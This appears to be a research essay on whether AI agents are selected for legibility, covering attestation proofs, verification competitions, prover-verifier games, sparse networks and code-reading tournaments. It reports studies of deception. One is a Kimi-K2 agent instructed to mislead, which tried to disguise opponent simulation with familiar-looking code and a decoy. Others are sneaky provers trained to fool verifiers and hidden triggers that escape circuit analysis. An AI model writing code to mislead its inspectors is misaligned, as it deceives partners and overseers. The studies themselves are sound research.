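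Sable and FlashProve both produce proofs about a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, because floating-point results can vary slightly between runs. Solberg's whole-number model picks the same most likely next token as the original at only 86.3 per cent of positions. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that, in tests of FlashProve, none of 192 replies from an ordinary version of the model matched the whole-number version at every position. An honest provider would therefore have to serve the whole-number version to get exact proofs. By default, FlashProve checks only one token per request, while Sable checks the whole reply.

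Neither proof shows that the committed model is trustworthy. If an agent uses outside tools, a proof that the model ran correctly does not show that the tools returned true information. Song explicitly states that his system does not guarantee this.

### What it costs to prove behaviour

Formal verification is the nearest practical counterpart to FairBot's search for a proof. It proves that a network behaves in a stated way for every input in some range. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, tested thirteen verification tools. In a typical problem, the tool must determine whether a network would still label an image correctly if every pixel changed slightly. The best tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other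 1,182.

The networks are small. The largest has 138 million parameters, while the model used to test FlashProve is about 2,900 times larger, and its verification problems concern small changes to particular images. Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, are harder to analyse. For the benchmark built around them, the designers chose shallow, narrow networks with at most 76,000 parameters. In another benchmark, the safety property must hold in every state a control system can be in, and the networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

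The time needed to verify a network does not depend on its size alone. When researchers first tried to verify a set of 13,000-parameter networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, some proofs took seconds, some took days and some never finished. On a newer set of image classifiers, trained to be easier to verify, the leading tool still failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each.

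The problems closest to an AI agent's conduct involve a classifier that should recognise when someone asks whether they are talking to a robot. The tools try to prove that it gives the right answer for a range of rephrased questions. But the classifier has only about 4,000 parameters, and its input comes from a language model that the proof does not cover. Nothing in the competition resembles a proof that a large language model would never copy a client's records.

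### How large the gap is

An inspector can use attestation to confirm which large model is running, at a few per cent of the cost of running the model. No tool can prove how a model of that size will behave in general. Identity is therefore much easier to prove than behaviour, as the argument for selection requires.

The gap remains even if agents do not trust chip manufacturers. If each of the 99,990,000 meetings required a Sable proof at 6.4 cents, the identity checks would cost $6.4 million instead of $0.1 million. The population with ten designs would then pay $16.4 million in total, while a population with 10,000 designs would still pay more than $10 billion.

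The price of an audit matters much more. If an audit cost 1,000 dollars instead of 1 million, auditing 10,000 designs would cost 10 million. Including the cost of the same identity proofs, the total would be 16.4 million, compared with 6.4 million for ten designs. If a specialised design were worth 5,000 dollars more to its owner, that extra value would then cover the design's audit even with a single user.

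The number of audits needed also depends on what counts as a design. Two customers may run the same model with different instructions, tools and stored memories, and one agent may be honest while the other is not. If an audit covers only one exact configuration, almost every customised agent needs its own audit. If it covers the model under any instructions, the result is far more useful but much harder to establish. Owners could avoid both problems by leaving an approved configuration unchanged, but the pressure towards uniformity would then extend to the instructions as well as the model.

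### Ways to need fewer or cheaper audits

Real agents would not deal with everyone. If each of the 10,000 agents had only twenty partners, there would be 200,000 inspections instead of nearly 100 million. Long relationships would reduce the cost further, because a $1 million audit spread over 10,000 deals adds only $100 to each, and partners who trust each other can check less often. This helps unusual designs survive in stable relationships, but not win new partners, who would have to pay for an audit when they could choose a common design that someone has already paid to audit.

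A good reputation can sometimes replace an audit. But if customers judge an agent by the record of its design, reputation also becomes more informative as the number of copies grows. Suppose a design has a fault that appears in one deal in 10,000. If 1,000 copies have made 100 deals each, the fault has probably appeared about ten times, and customers can learn how serious it is. If the design has only one copy, and it has made 100 deals, there is only a 1 per cent chance that the fault has appeared. Reputation helps unusual designs more if it belongs to the owner, because customers may accept an unfamiliar agent from a company they trust.

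Sampling can reduce the work needed to prove that a computation was correct. Song's system checks k randomly chosen pieces of the computation. If a fraction f of it is wrong, the check catches this with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. Ten samples catch the fault 99.9 per cent of the time if half of the computation is wrong, but less than 10 per cent of the time if only 1 per cent is wrong. Song's default settings therefore tolerate errors in just under half of the computation. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiply the work needed for a proof by 6.6.

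Other sampling methods need even less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one that takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a computation by a model with 7 billion parameters and about 12 milliseconds to check it. The paper compares this with 388 seconds for an older system to produce a full proof. A similar scheme in *TensorCommitments* (2026) adds about 1 per cent to the running time of a model with 13 billion parameters. These methods reduce the computation needed to verify an agent's identity but not its behaviour, so they strengthen the advantage of known designs.

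Inspectors can also sample an agent's behaviour by testing it. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that appears in one deal in 10,000, they need about 30,000 independent tests. At the prices Solberg gives, running the model on 30,000 requests of 4,096 tokens would cost roughly 40 dollars, and proving that the committed model produced every answer would cost about 1,900 dollars. Testing could therefore make audits affordable for agents with unusual designs, provided that agents cannot recognise the tests.

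Another option is to certify a limit on what an agent can do. Suppose a small program screens a purchasing agent's payments before they reach the bank, and rejects any above 500 dollars or to an unapproved account. An auditor can check that program once, and any agent can then use it. The total cost is A + N(N − 1)i, however many designs there are. Ladner and colleagues include a similar proposal, in which small verified networks screen the inputs of larger language systems. The population still becomes more uniform, but in its safeguards rather than its agents. Such a program can block a forbidden payment but cannot check whether the agent's advice about which supplier to use is honest.

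Automated auditors may reduce A the most. Two researchers built vibecheck, the tool that came second in the 2026 competition, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It solved 3,108 of the 3,373 problems, 56 fewer than the winner. The organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it, while an established tool gave 94 that were wrong or lacked the required evidence. If automation cut the price of an audit from 1 million dollars to 10,000, the specialised design worth 5,000 dollars more per user would need two users instead of 200 to cover the cost of its audit.

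Vibecheck makes it easier to build an inspection tool, but it works on the same small networks as its competitors. The competition also requires networks and properties in standard formats, and designers have another reason to use those formats when inspection tools depend on them. An auditor based on a common AI model might also share the errors of the agents it audits.

### Certificates and identifiers for agents

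If an independent certifier audits an agent, all of its partners can rely on the result, so even agents that would not trust each other's reports can avoid duplicate audits. In *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025), each agent has a permanent digital identity and exchanges signed statements from third parties at the start of a conversation. *AgentDID* (2026) describes how a certifier could issue such statements. The certifier first verifies which language model an agent uses, then checks whether the agent has access to the tools it claims to have. Neither check establishes how the agent will treat its partners.

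Some proposals try to add that information. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) separates an agent's identity credential, which states whom it acts for and with what authority, from a profile that makes a limited claim about its reliability. *TessIndex* (2026) gives each agent a random 96-bit identifier and links it to a contract stating the conditions for verifying the agent. A certificate of this kind could let a client compare agents by what they reliably do, whatever their design. But someone still has to test each design first, so the certificate spreads the cost A over more inspectors without reducing it.

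Inspectors must also decide which certifiers to trust. *Beyond DNS* (2025), a proposal for an index of agents, lets clients accept only certain certifiers, consult a reputation score for each certifier, or require at least two independent audits. If two audits cost twice as much as one, the specialised design would need 400 users instead of 200. A certifier that has already analysed a design can certify another copy for little more than the cost of an identity check, so certifiers could charge owners of common designs less.

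Simpler identifiers require almost no resources but provide less evidence. *AI Identity* explains that under one existing standard, an agent publishes a card listing its name, address and skills. According to *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025), trust in these cards rests on a secure web connection and an optional access token. These can show which website a card came from, but not whether the card's claims are true.

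*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a public registry, which does not exist yet, to connect AI agents to legal entities similar to companies. An agent would sign its credential with a private key, and a bank or another agent would check the signature against the registry. Computers already perform billions of comparable checks every day, so each identity check could cost very little.

The registry would identify who is responsible for an agent, so it could help unusual designs in a way that a list of approved models would not. A client could deal with an unaudited agent if the entity behind it had enough money to pay for any harm. This would work like the warranties discussed earlier and have the same limits.

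## Training experiments on the capability cost of legibility

The participants in the 2012 online exchange about self-modifying agents disagreed about how much capability an agent would lose by making itself legible. One of them doubted that an agent could rewrite every algorithm in a more readable form. An agent that turned itself into a regular expression (a simple pattern for searching text) could do only what regular expressions can do. The same participant worried that code rewritten to suit one partner's method of analysis might not suit another's.

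Another participant replied that an agent needs to settle only some of its behaviour to cooperate. It could choose a plain strategy for one deal, follow it until the deal ended and then go back to deciding as usual. The doubter accepted that a separate "cooperation routine" might be enough, but feared that other agents would search it for bugs to exploit.

Researchers have since trained language models to write solutions that others can check, and built networks whose inner workings are easier to understand. These experiments bear on both the doubt and the reply.

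### Solutions that a weaker model can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used grade-school mathematics problems and models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, which are now far behind newer ones. They first trained a model only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution were slower and less accurate with these solutions than with those the model wrote before training, especially on problems the model often got wrong.

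To keep the solutions readable, the researchers set up a game between a prover, which writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier, which scores them. Each round has two phases:

1. The verifier trains on correct and incorrect solutions from the original prover and those of earlier rounds, so that it scores the correct ones higher.
2. The prover trains by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. A prompt assigns it one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns most for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it earns most for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.

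Both models start each round from their original weights, so only the mix of solutions used to train the verifier changes. The aim is to produce a helpful prover whose correct solutions the verifier accepts, and a verifier that no sneaky prover of the same kind can fool.

Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find errors that fooled the verifier. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and with fewer mistakes. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the original model's, and many more of them were correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the helpful prover's accuracy at 60 per cent, against 80 per cent for the unreadable model trained for correctness alone. The unreadable model therefore solved a third more problems, which is less than the 45 per cent advantage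 the more capable agent needed in the earlier partner-choice example.

Some of this gap may come from the training method. In the version that worked best, the reward depends on how far a solution's score is above the average for its batch. In the helpful role, a correct solution that scores 0.5 above average gets a reward of 0.5, and an incorrect one with the same score gets -0.5. Any solution that scores below average gets -1, even if it is correct. A correct but unconvincing solution can therefore get a lower reward than a convincing mistake. The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness first, but with it the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. Another possible cause is that a single network played both roles. The helpful prover's accuracy fell near the end of each round, perhaps because training in the sneaky role affected the weights the two roles shared.

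A client can also reject a bad checkable solution and ask for another, an advantage that accuracy figures leave out. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.6, attempts are independent and the verifier makes no mistakes. Two attempts then solve 1 − 0.4² = 84 per cent of problems, which is more than the unreadable model solves in one, and the client needs 1.4 attempts on average. The gain would be smaller in practice, because real models tend to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems and real verifiers make mistakes. But a client could still recover some of the lost accuracy with extra computation. Similarly, an automated search recovered part of the loss in the experiment with ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

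### A separate translator

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the legibility tax, because their prover's reasoning also had to serve as its explanation. They suggested that one model could find the answer using whatever reasoning worked best, and a second could turn that reasoning into something checkable.

Kim and Lee tested this idea with smaller models. They trained a solver with 7 billion parameters for correct answers only, then kept it fixed. A translator, built from the same base model, learned to rewrite the solver's working without changing the final answer. Its goal was to get a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters to accept the working when the answer was right. As in the earlier game, a sneaky version tried to make wrong answers look convincing. It received the correct answer in advance, so it could avoid that answer without solving the problem.

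| Model | Correct answers on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Base model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator together | 56.9% |
| One model trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8 per cent of cases, so translation lost almost no accuracy. This supports the reply from 2012, because the solver kept its abilities when only the part meant for others had to be readable.

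The contribution of the separation itself is less certain. The model trained in the ordinary game lost far more accuracy than the 2024 model, but it also had to write its checkable solution without reasoning first. Kim and Lee say this lack of prior reasoning could have been another main cause of the tax. If so, a single model could avoid much of the loss without a translator by working privately before it writes its explanation.

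The translator may also roughly double the computation needed for an answer, since it can write as much text as the solver, up to 2,048 tokens. The solver still gets 43 per cent of its answers wrong, and the translator has to keep those answers too. A client benefits only if the verifier rejects them. The sneaky translator needed more training in the second round to produce convincing errors, which suggests that the verifier was improving. Kim and Lee saw the honest translations become shorter and better structured, but they did not test whether people could check them more easily.

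### Networks with few connections

A network that learns to write readable solutions is still as hard to understand internally as before. In an ordinary network, most units in one layer connect to most units in the next, and a single unit often takes part in several unrelated tasks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and removed most of these connections by setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

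To measure how readable the models were, the researchers used 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest group of units that could do it to a fixed standard with every other unit held at its average value. They call such a group and its connections a circuit. A sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model (one with ordinary connections) that predicted code equally well.

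One circuit, with only nine connections, determines whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. In an early layer, one unit detects the opening mark and another registers its type. A later layer finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

Another circuit tracks whether a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers inferred that a very long list would weaken this signal and cause the model to close a nested list incorrectly. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. An inspecting agent would want this kind of knowledge, because studying the mechanism revealed a failure on unfamiliar inputs. But each of the three circuits the researchers studied in detail took one person about a day, and the tasks were far simpler than anything a client would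 pay for.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, for both training and running, as dense models of similar ability. Even a hundredfold increase is more than the cryptographic proofs described earlier require. Modern chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 chip, for example, can do about 989 trillion operations a second this way, but only about 60 trillion with its general-purpose circuits. The zeros scattered through a sparse model usually prevent the chip from using its fastest circuits. Many units in the sparse models also stop responding during training, which wastes more computation.

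The researchers expect better software and training methods to reduce the difference but not eliminate it, because even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra wiring to send each weight to the right place. They conclude that such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems.

Making a model of fixed size sparser makes it less capable but more readable. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same improves both capability and readability. The researchers have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

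### Networks built from readable units

Another design changes what each unit computes instead of removing connections. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) reports that a small language model of this kind performs as well as a conventional one. Each readable unit starts with two values between 0 and 1, A and B, which represent how strongly two features are present in the text. It calculates either A × B, which is high when both features are present, or A × (1 − B), which is high when only the first is.

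These values are easy to interpret only if they are usually close to 0 or 1. Oskin therefore added a training penalty of v(1 − v) for each value v, which is greatest at one half and zero at either end. The result was a much worse model. To see why, let μ be the average of v over many inputs. The average penalty is then

E[v(1 − v)] = μ(1 − μ) − Var(v).

The penalty cannot distinguish a useful detector from a constant that carries no information. A value that is 1 on half the inputs and 0 on the rest has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its average penalty is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. A value that is always 1 has a variance of zero, and its average penalty is also zero. Training often produced constants, and only 2 per cent of the values in the model's feed-forward layers, which transform the signal at each word, were both decisive and responsive to the input.

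Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, the model's perplexity was 240. It was 153 when Oskin did not apply the penalty to the feed-forward layers.

He then added a second penalty for any value whose variance was below 0.003. This penalty does not affect a detector that responds to 1 per cent of words, because its variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The share of decisive and responsive values rose to 25 per cent and perplexity fell to 144. In the final version, each unit could learn a mixture of its readable calculation and a conventional one. The share reached 78 per cent in the feed-forward layers and 50 per cent in the attention layers, which move information between words.

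The failed version shows how rewarding a measure of legibility in training can go wrong. A value that never changes is very easy to read but adds nothing to the model's ability. Inspectors who favour plain code could create a similar problem if they do not also check that the code does something useful.

Oskin's final model matched a conventional model on perplexity and LAMBADA and did slightly better on a grammar test. Both models had 125 million parameters and were trained on the same data. This suggests that readability need not reduce ability, but the evidence is limited. Oskin trained each version only once, so chance could hide a small difference, and the final model is about 3,200 times smaller than the one used to test FlashProve. Training also became unstable when more than about half the units in a feed-forward layer were fully readable, so the final model mixes fully readable units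 with others that are not.

### Training a network so that proofs succeed

Developers can also use certified training, which trains a network so that a computer can prove one fact about it, even if nobody understands how the network works. It is most common for image classifiers, where the fact is usually that small changes to an image's pixels cannot change the label the network gives it.

A classifier's ordinary accuracy is the share of test images it labels correctly. Its certified accuracy is the share it labels correctly and for which a tool can prove that no permitted change to the image would alter the label. Certified accuracy therefore cannot be higher than ordinary accuracy.

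A common method calculates the range of values each unit could take if the pixels varied within their limits. These ranges can be much too wide. Suppose two units both copy an input x that lies between −1 and 1, and a third subtracts one copy from the other, so its value is always 0. A tool that treats the units separately uses only the fact that each copy lies between −1 and 1, so it calculates a range of −2 to 2 for the difference.

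Certified training favours networks with narrow calculated ranges. It therefore discourages calculations in which large values cancel out, even if they would make the classifier more accurate. Networks trained this way usually label unaltered images less accurately than those trained for accuracy alone, and this gap tends to grow with the size of the change they must withstand. The training makes proofs easier but does not guarantee them, as the unfinished problems in the verification competition showed.

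An agent might lose little capability if clients only want proof of a narrow property, such as a limit on payments, but it could lose much more if they want proof of how it will act in every situation it might face.

### Does readability have to reduce accuracy?

Machine-learning researchers disagree about whether readable models must be less accurate. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She disputes that accuracy has to suffer, especially when the data consist of meaningful measurements such as a person's age or past debts. Oskin also lists several earlier language-model designs that made parts of the computation easier to read with little or no loss of quality. In one case, the designers warned that such changes can hide some features, so an apparent gain in readability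 may not extend to the whole model.

The disagreement depends largely on whether a task has a short, accurate solution. Closing quotation marks has one that needs only nine connections. Nobody knows whether negotiating a contract or repairing a large program has one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply. Rudin's argument could therefore hold for some tasks and the findings from sparse models for others.

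The experiments also measure different kinds of loss, which would affect selection differently. The model in the 2024 game was less accurate than the one trained for correctness. If each correct answer earns the same amount, an agent whose accuracy falls from 80 to 60 per cent loses a quarter of its income from such work, whatever that amount is. Being trusted would have to bring the agent enough extra work to make up the loss.

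The owner of a sparse model can match a dense model's ability by paying for more computation. If a dense agent uses 2 cents' worth of computation in a deal, an equally capable sparse agent would use between 2 and 20 dollars' worth. When the client will not trust a dense agent, the sparse agent is still profitable on a deal that earns its owner 25 dollars, but not on one that earns 1 dollar. This cost therefore favours legible agents where a lot of money depends on a little computation, such as approving a large transfer, and excludes them from long tasks with small margins.

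No known method produces a readable network as capable as the best current systems. Sparse models have remained readable only up to tens of millions of non-zero weights, and Oskin's design has matched a conventional model only at 125 million parameters. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it, and warn that this gap may widen as models grow. If it did, clients who insisted on understanding the whole network would have to accept agents that fell further behind the most capable ones.

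### What a readable part reveals about the rest

Owners could avoid much of this loss by making only one part of an agent readable, if clients would accept that as evidence. Whether clients should accept it depends on what they want to know.

A translated solution is enough for a mathematics problem, because if every step is valid, the answer is right however the solver found it. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility, which lets a reader check a solution, from an explanation of how the model reached it. A client who asks an agent to recommend a supplier may need both. The agent could truthfully write that the supplier has low prices and a good delivery record, even though it chose that supplier because the agent's owner receives a commission. Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if it gives the same final answer as the solver, so this recommendation would meet their standard.

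A translator may have one advantage for oversight. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training a model's own working to look good might encourage the model to hide its intentions. Training a separate translator to be convincing instead puts less pressure on the solver to disguise its working, although that working may be hard to follow.

Gao and colleagues tried to link a readable model to an unreadable one more directly. They trained a readable, sparse model alongside a dense one, with added connections, called bridges, that convert each model's internal signals into the other's. They then chose a unit in the sparse model that represented the type of quotation mark, changed its value from double to single, and sent the change across a bridge. The dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker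 effect. So studying the sparse model revealed something about how the dense one worked, at least for the two signals they tested.

The bridges do not rule out hidden behaviour elsewhere. The researchers find a circuit by discarding whatever the task does not need, so a component that acts only in other situations, such as one that responds to a secret password, would be missing from the explanation but still in the model. Their circuits also fall short of a stricter test, which gives each supposedly irrelevant unit values from unrelated text instead of its average. Gao and colleagues propose training bridged models on narrow but important subjects such as deception. That would require examples of the behaviour, which an inspector might not have for an agent designed to conceal it.

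A cooperation routine could give a client a firmer guarantee if the routine controls what the agent does. One participant in the 2012 exchange compared the routine to a contract backed by a powerful government. In software, the owner could allow only the routine to send payments or sign agreements, as with the payment-screening program described earlier. The guarantee would then hold even if the unreadable part of the agent had bad aims.

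The routine would help less where the client relies on the agent's judgement, because it would have to pass on a decision made by the unreadable part. If owners used such routines widely, selection for legibility might reduce capability only slightly, but clients would still know very little about how their agents behave outside the routine's control.

### Readable to a person, a program or another agent

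Some evidence also supports the worry that code written for one reader may not suit another. Kirchner and colleagues varied the verifier's size, measured by the computation used to train it. Training went similarly with verifiers about 60 to 1,000 times smaller than the prover. With a verifier 10,000 times smaller, training was unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover performed well, but its solutions were again hard to read and the verifier did not become harder to fool. The researchers could not rule out that different training settings would have helped.

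The verifier of equal size is the most like a peer agent of these. If the result holds more widely, agents of similar ability may put little pressure on each other to write in a way people can follow. They might then avoid the legibility tax, but human overseers would lose the benefit of readable solutions. The agents might not gain much protection either, because a verifier that is easy to fool would judge potential partners poorly.

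Satisfying a small verifier does not always help people. In another version of the game, the prover earned its reward for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answer was right. The verifiers generally became harder to fool, but people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions. This evidence is weak because it came from a pilot study with design flaws.

In Oskin's model, readability to a program also differs from readability to a person. Although 78 per cent of the values in the feed-forward layers clearly respond to some feature of the text, only 39 per cent of the units could be matched to a category of words a person could name. Adjusting for the way each layer represents information raised this to 65 per cent. Another program might be able to use a reliable signal that has no name in any human language.

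Some of the readable model's predictions also had shorter explanations. After the words "The cat is much bigger", a conventional model's prediction of "than" depended on about 1,200 parts of the network. In a version of Oskin's model with an extra penalty for units that respond together, the same prediction depended on about 15. Other predictions still depended on hundreds of parts.

An inspector like DupocBot needs a different kind of legibility, because it has to find a short proof of what its partner will do. Small circuits might make such proofs easier to find, but even a few lines of code can be hard to prove things about, as CupodBot shows. Researchers could measure this kind of legibility directly by giving one agent a fixed amount of computation to predict another's choices in unfamiliar deals. Repeating the test with more and less readable versions of the second agent would show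 how much ability its owner has to give up for each improvement in the predictions.

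## Tournaments in which programs read each other

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how accurately language models can predict a program's behaviour from its code. They then had a model write programs that play against each other with their code visible.

### How accurately language models read a program

The test used 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, taken from a public library and ranging from 23 to 278 lines long. A model had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The researchers ran the programs to find the right answers. They repeated the test with comments removed and class names hidden, and again with every name in the code scrambled.

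| Model | Original code | Class names hidden | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning first | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3, answering at once | 81.7% | 77.2% | 72.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters), reasoning first | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters), answering at once | 56.4% | 58.1% | 43.6% |

Scrambling the names lowered o4-mini's accuracy by about 3 points and the small Qwen model's by 9 or more. Clear names in code therefore help weak inspectors most. All these models are well behind current ones, which would probably do better.

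An accuracy of 88 per cent is less reassuring when a mistake loses much more than a correct judgement gains. With the trust game's payoffs of 25 and −100, if 88 per cent of the agents that Alice judges to be cooperative really are, trusting one gains her 0.88 × 25 − 0.12 × 100 = 10 on average, compared with 25 if her judgement were always right. An agent that inspectors misread less often could therefore win the contract even if it takes just as long to read.

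The models made significantly more mistakes about programs that act partly at random. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner do not compare accuracy on short and long programs, which would have tested whether simple designs are easier to judge.

### The programs that a language model writes

In the second experiment, two agents based on the language model Kimi-K2 played ten matches against each other. Before each match, each agent described a strategy in ordinary language and then turned it into a Python program. It could see its opponent's program from the previous match. Its own program received the opponent's current code and could analyse it while playing.

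The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma, repeated for ten rounds per match, and the Coin Game, in which a red player and a blue player move around a small grid and collect coins. A player gains one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. Cooperating means leaving the other player's coins alone.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to maximise their score, told others to do so as cooperatively as possible, and allowed a third group to mislead their opponents. All three types generally scored best against cooperative agents. The other two types exploited the cooperative agents only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents.

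The researchers measured each program's complexity by counting the separate paths through its code and estimating how much effort a reader would need to understand it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both measures fell steadily from match to match. In the Coin Game, both rose until the last match, when they dropped slightly.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner attribute the fall to the agents discovering that simple rules similar to tit-for-tat score well and are hard to exploit. The agents therefore dropped the parts of their programs that analysed the opponent's code. The fall could also look like selection for legibility, but the programs relied on the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. They became simpler as they inspected each other less, which one would not expect if inspection were causing the simplicity.

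Kimi-K2 kept reading the opponent's previous program between matches, and only 9.9 per cent of its later strategies did not react to what the opponent had done. But reading a long program did not reduce the reader's score. The Coin Game, which requires planning on a grid, produced longer and more complicated programs under the same conditions. The paper does not compare complexity with payoff, so it cannot show whether simpler programs earned more within either game.

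Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then applied the replicator equation to the average scores, starting with a third of the population following each instruction. In the Coin Game, agents told only to maximise their score took over. The Prisoner's Dilemma had two stable outcomes, in which agents were either all cooperative or all deceptive. The researchers suggest that cooperation did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma because tit-for-tat is easy to write as a program. Simplicity may therefore have helped cooperative agents carry out their strategy correctly, even if it did nothing to win their partners' trust.

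### Code that is meant to mislead

In one Coin Game match, a deceptive agent noticed that its opponent always followed the same simple rule for choosing a coin. It planned to predict the opponent's next move and choose its own accordingly. To hide this, it told its programmer (the same model in a second role) to reuse the opponent's functions so that the code would look "harmless and familiar". It also told the programmer to add a decoy function resembling a simple rule and never to mention simulation.

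The finished program did not include the decoy. It reused the opponent's functions and gave the prediction step an uninformative name, but anyone who follows the loop at the end can see that it works out the opponent's reply to each possible move, so the deception would have worked only on a hasty reader. The plan still shows how an agent could exploit a preference for common designs, because code that resembles an approved program may be checked less carefully.

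An appendix describes a smaller experiment in which DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs that cooperate with similar programs. The instructions suggested a rule of thumb that a program under five lines long was probably simple and might deserve cooperation, but that it was better to "be cautious" with long, complex code. Across ten pairs of independently written programs, 85.5 per cent of moves were cooperative. Once both programs had cooperated in a round, they nearly always continued to cooperate.

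The argument for selection predicts this preference, but the researchers' prompt suggested it. They did not run the experiment without the suggestion, so its effect is unknown. DefectBot also fits in fewer than five lines, so an inspector that trusted short code without reading it would be easy to exploit.

### A tournament between human-written programs

In 2013, AlexMennen, a member of the forum LessWrong, organised a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament for programs that could read each other's code. Each pair of the 21 entries played a single round, and each program had ten seconds to choose. According to *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results*, the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and acted at random, with the winner defecting 80 per cent of the time.

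Luck strongly influenced the scores. Three identical CooperateBots scored 24, 26 and 28, so one participant ran the tournament another 100 times and averaged the results.

| Entrant | What the program did | Original score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperated with CooperateBots; otherwise waited nine seconds and defected | 33 | 37.08 |
| selbram | Analysed its opponent, but always defected | 34 | 36.15 |
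| Margaret Sy | Defected at random 80 per cent of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| BloodyShrimp | Simulated its opponent and tried to exploit other simulators | 34 | 34.37 |
| Three CooperateBots | Always cooperated | 24 to 28 | 26.06 to 26.12 |
| SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot | Searched the opponent's code for certain words | 20 | 24.24 |

The two best programs in the reruns almost always defected, and they did well because many inspectors were poor at recognising defectors. A common test, used by the sample entry in the contest rules, was whether the opponent would cooperate with a CooperateBot. Quinn's program would pass that test and then defect against the program that had run it. Another entrant also cooperated with CooperateBots, hoping to trick other inspectors.

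Quinn's program was also slow to simulate, and this illegibility hurt opponents that inspected it carefully. An opponent that simulated it twice could use up 18 seconds, exceed the ten-second limit, and score 0 instead of the 1 it would have got for mutual defection. Quinn explained that anyone who checked this thoroughly would discover the defection anyway, so the delay could only lower a rival's score. HonoreDB's program, which was designed to simulate its opponent twice, ran out of time this way.

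Many inspections failed for simpler reasons. The lowest-scoring program cooperated with selbram's because it found the word "quine", a term for a program that reproduces its own code. It would also have cooperated with DefectBot, whose code contained none of the words it searched for. Another program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that ran code of its own. A participant examined every program that had cooperated with selbram's and found that all but two would always have cooperated with a plain DefectBot. The complexity of selbram's program therefore did little to gain their cooperation.

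Two people who submitted CooperateBots were in effect counting on legibility to help them. One expected other programs to cooperate with a CooperateBot but to have trouble cooperating with each other. The other had tested a CooperateBot against strategies from the forum discussion, and it had ranked fairly high. The three CooperateBots were as easy to read as a program can be, but opponents could exploit them, and they came 16th, 17th and 18th in the reruns.

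The results do not show a general advantage for short programs either. A participant who analysed the entries called four too long to work through in detail. Those four averaged 32.5 points in the reruns, compared with 28.8 for the other 17. Four programs are too few to show that length helped, especially since one always defected and another kept crashing.

The same participant had planned to penalise code that was hard to analyse. The unfinished program would have treated the use of certain language features, such as redefining syntax, as defection. Enough inspectors like this would have given other entrants a reason to write plainer code. But BloodyShrimp warned that such an inspector would probably get too many mutual defections to win. Refusing to cooperate with illegible partners lowers an inspector's score unless it can replace them with legible ones, which was impossible in this tournament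 because every program had to play every other.

Another commenter suggested letting each program include proofs about its own behaviour, which the tournament software would check. An inspector could then rely on the proofs instead of reading the code. A long, capable program might be as easy to verify as a short one, if its author could find the proofs.

### Strategies written in ordinary language

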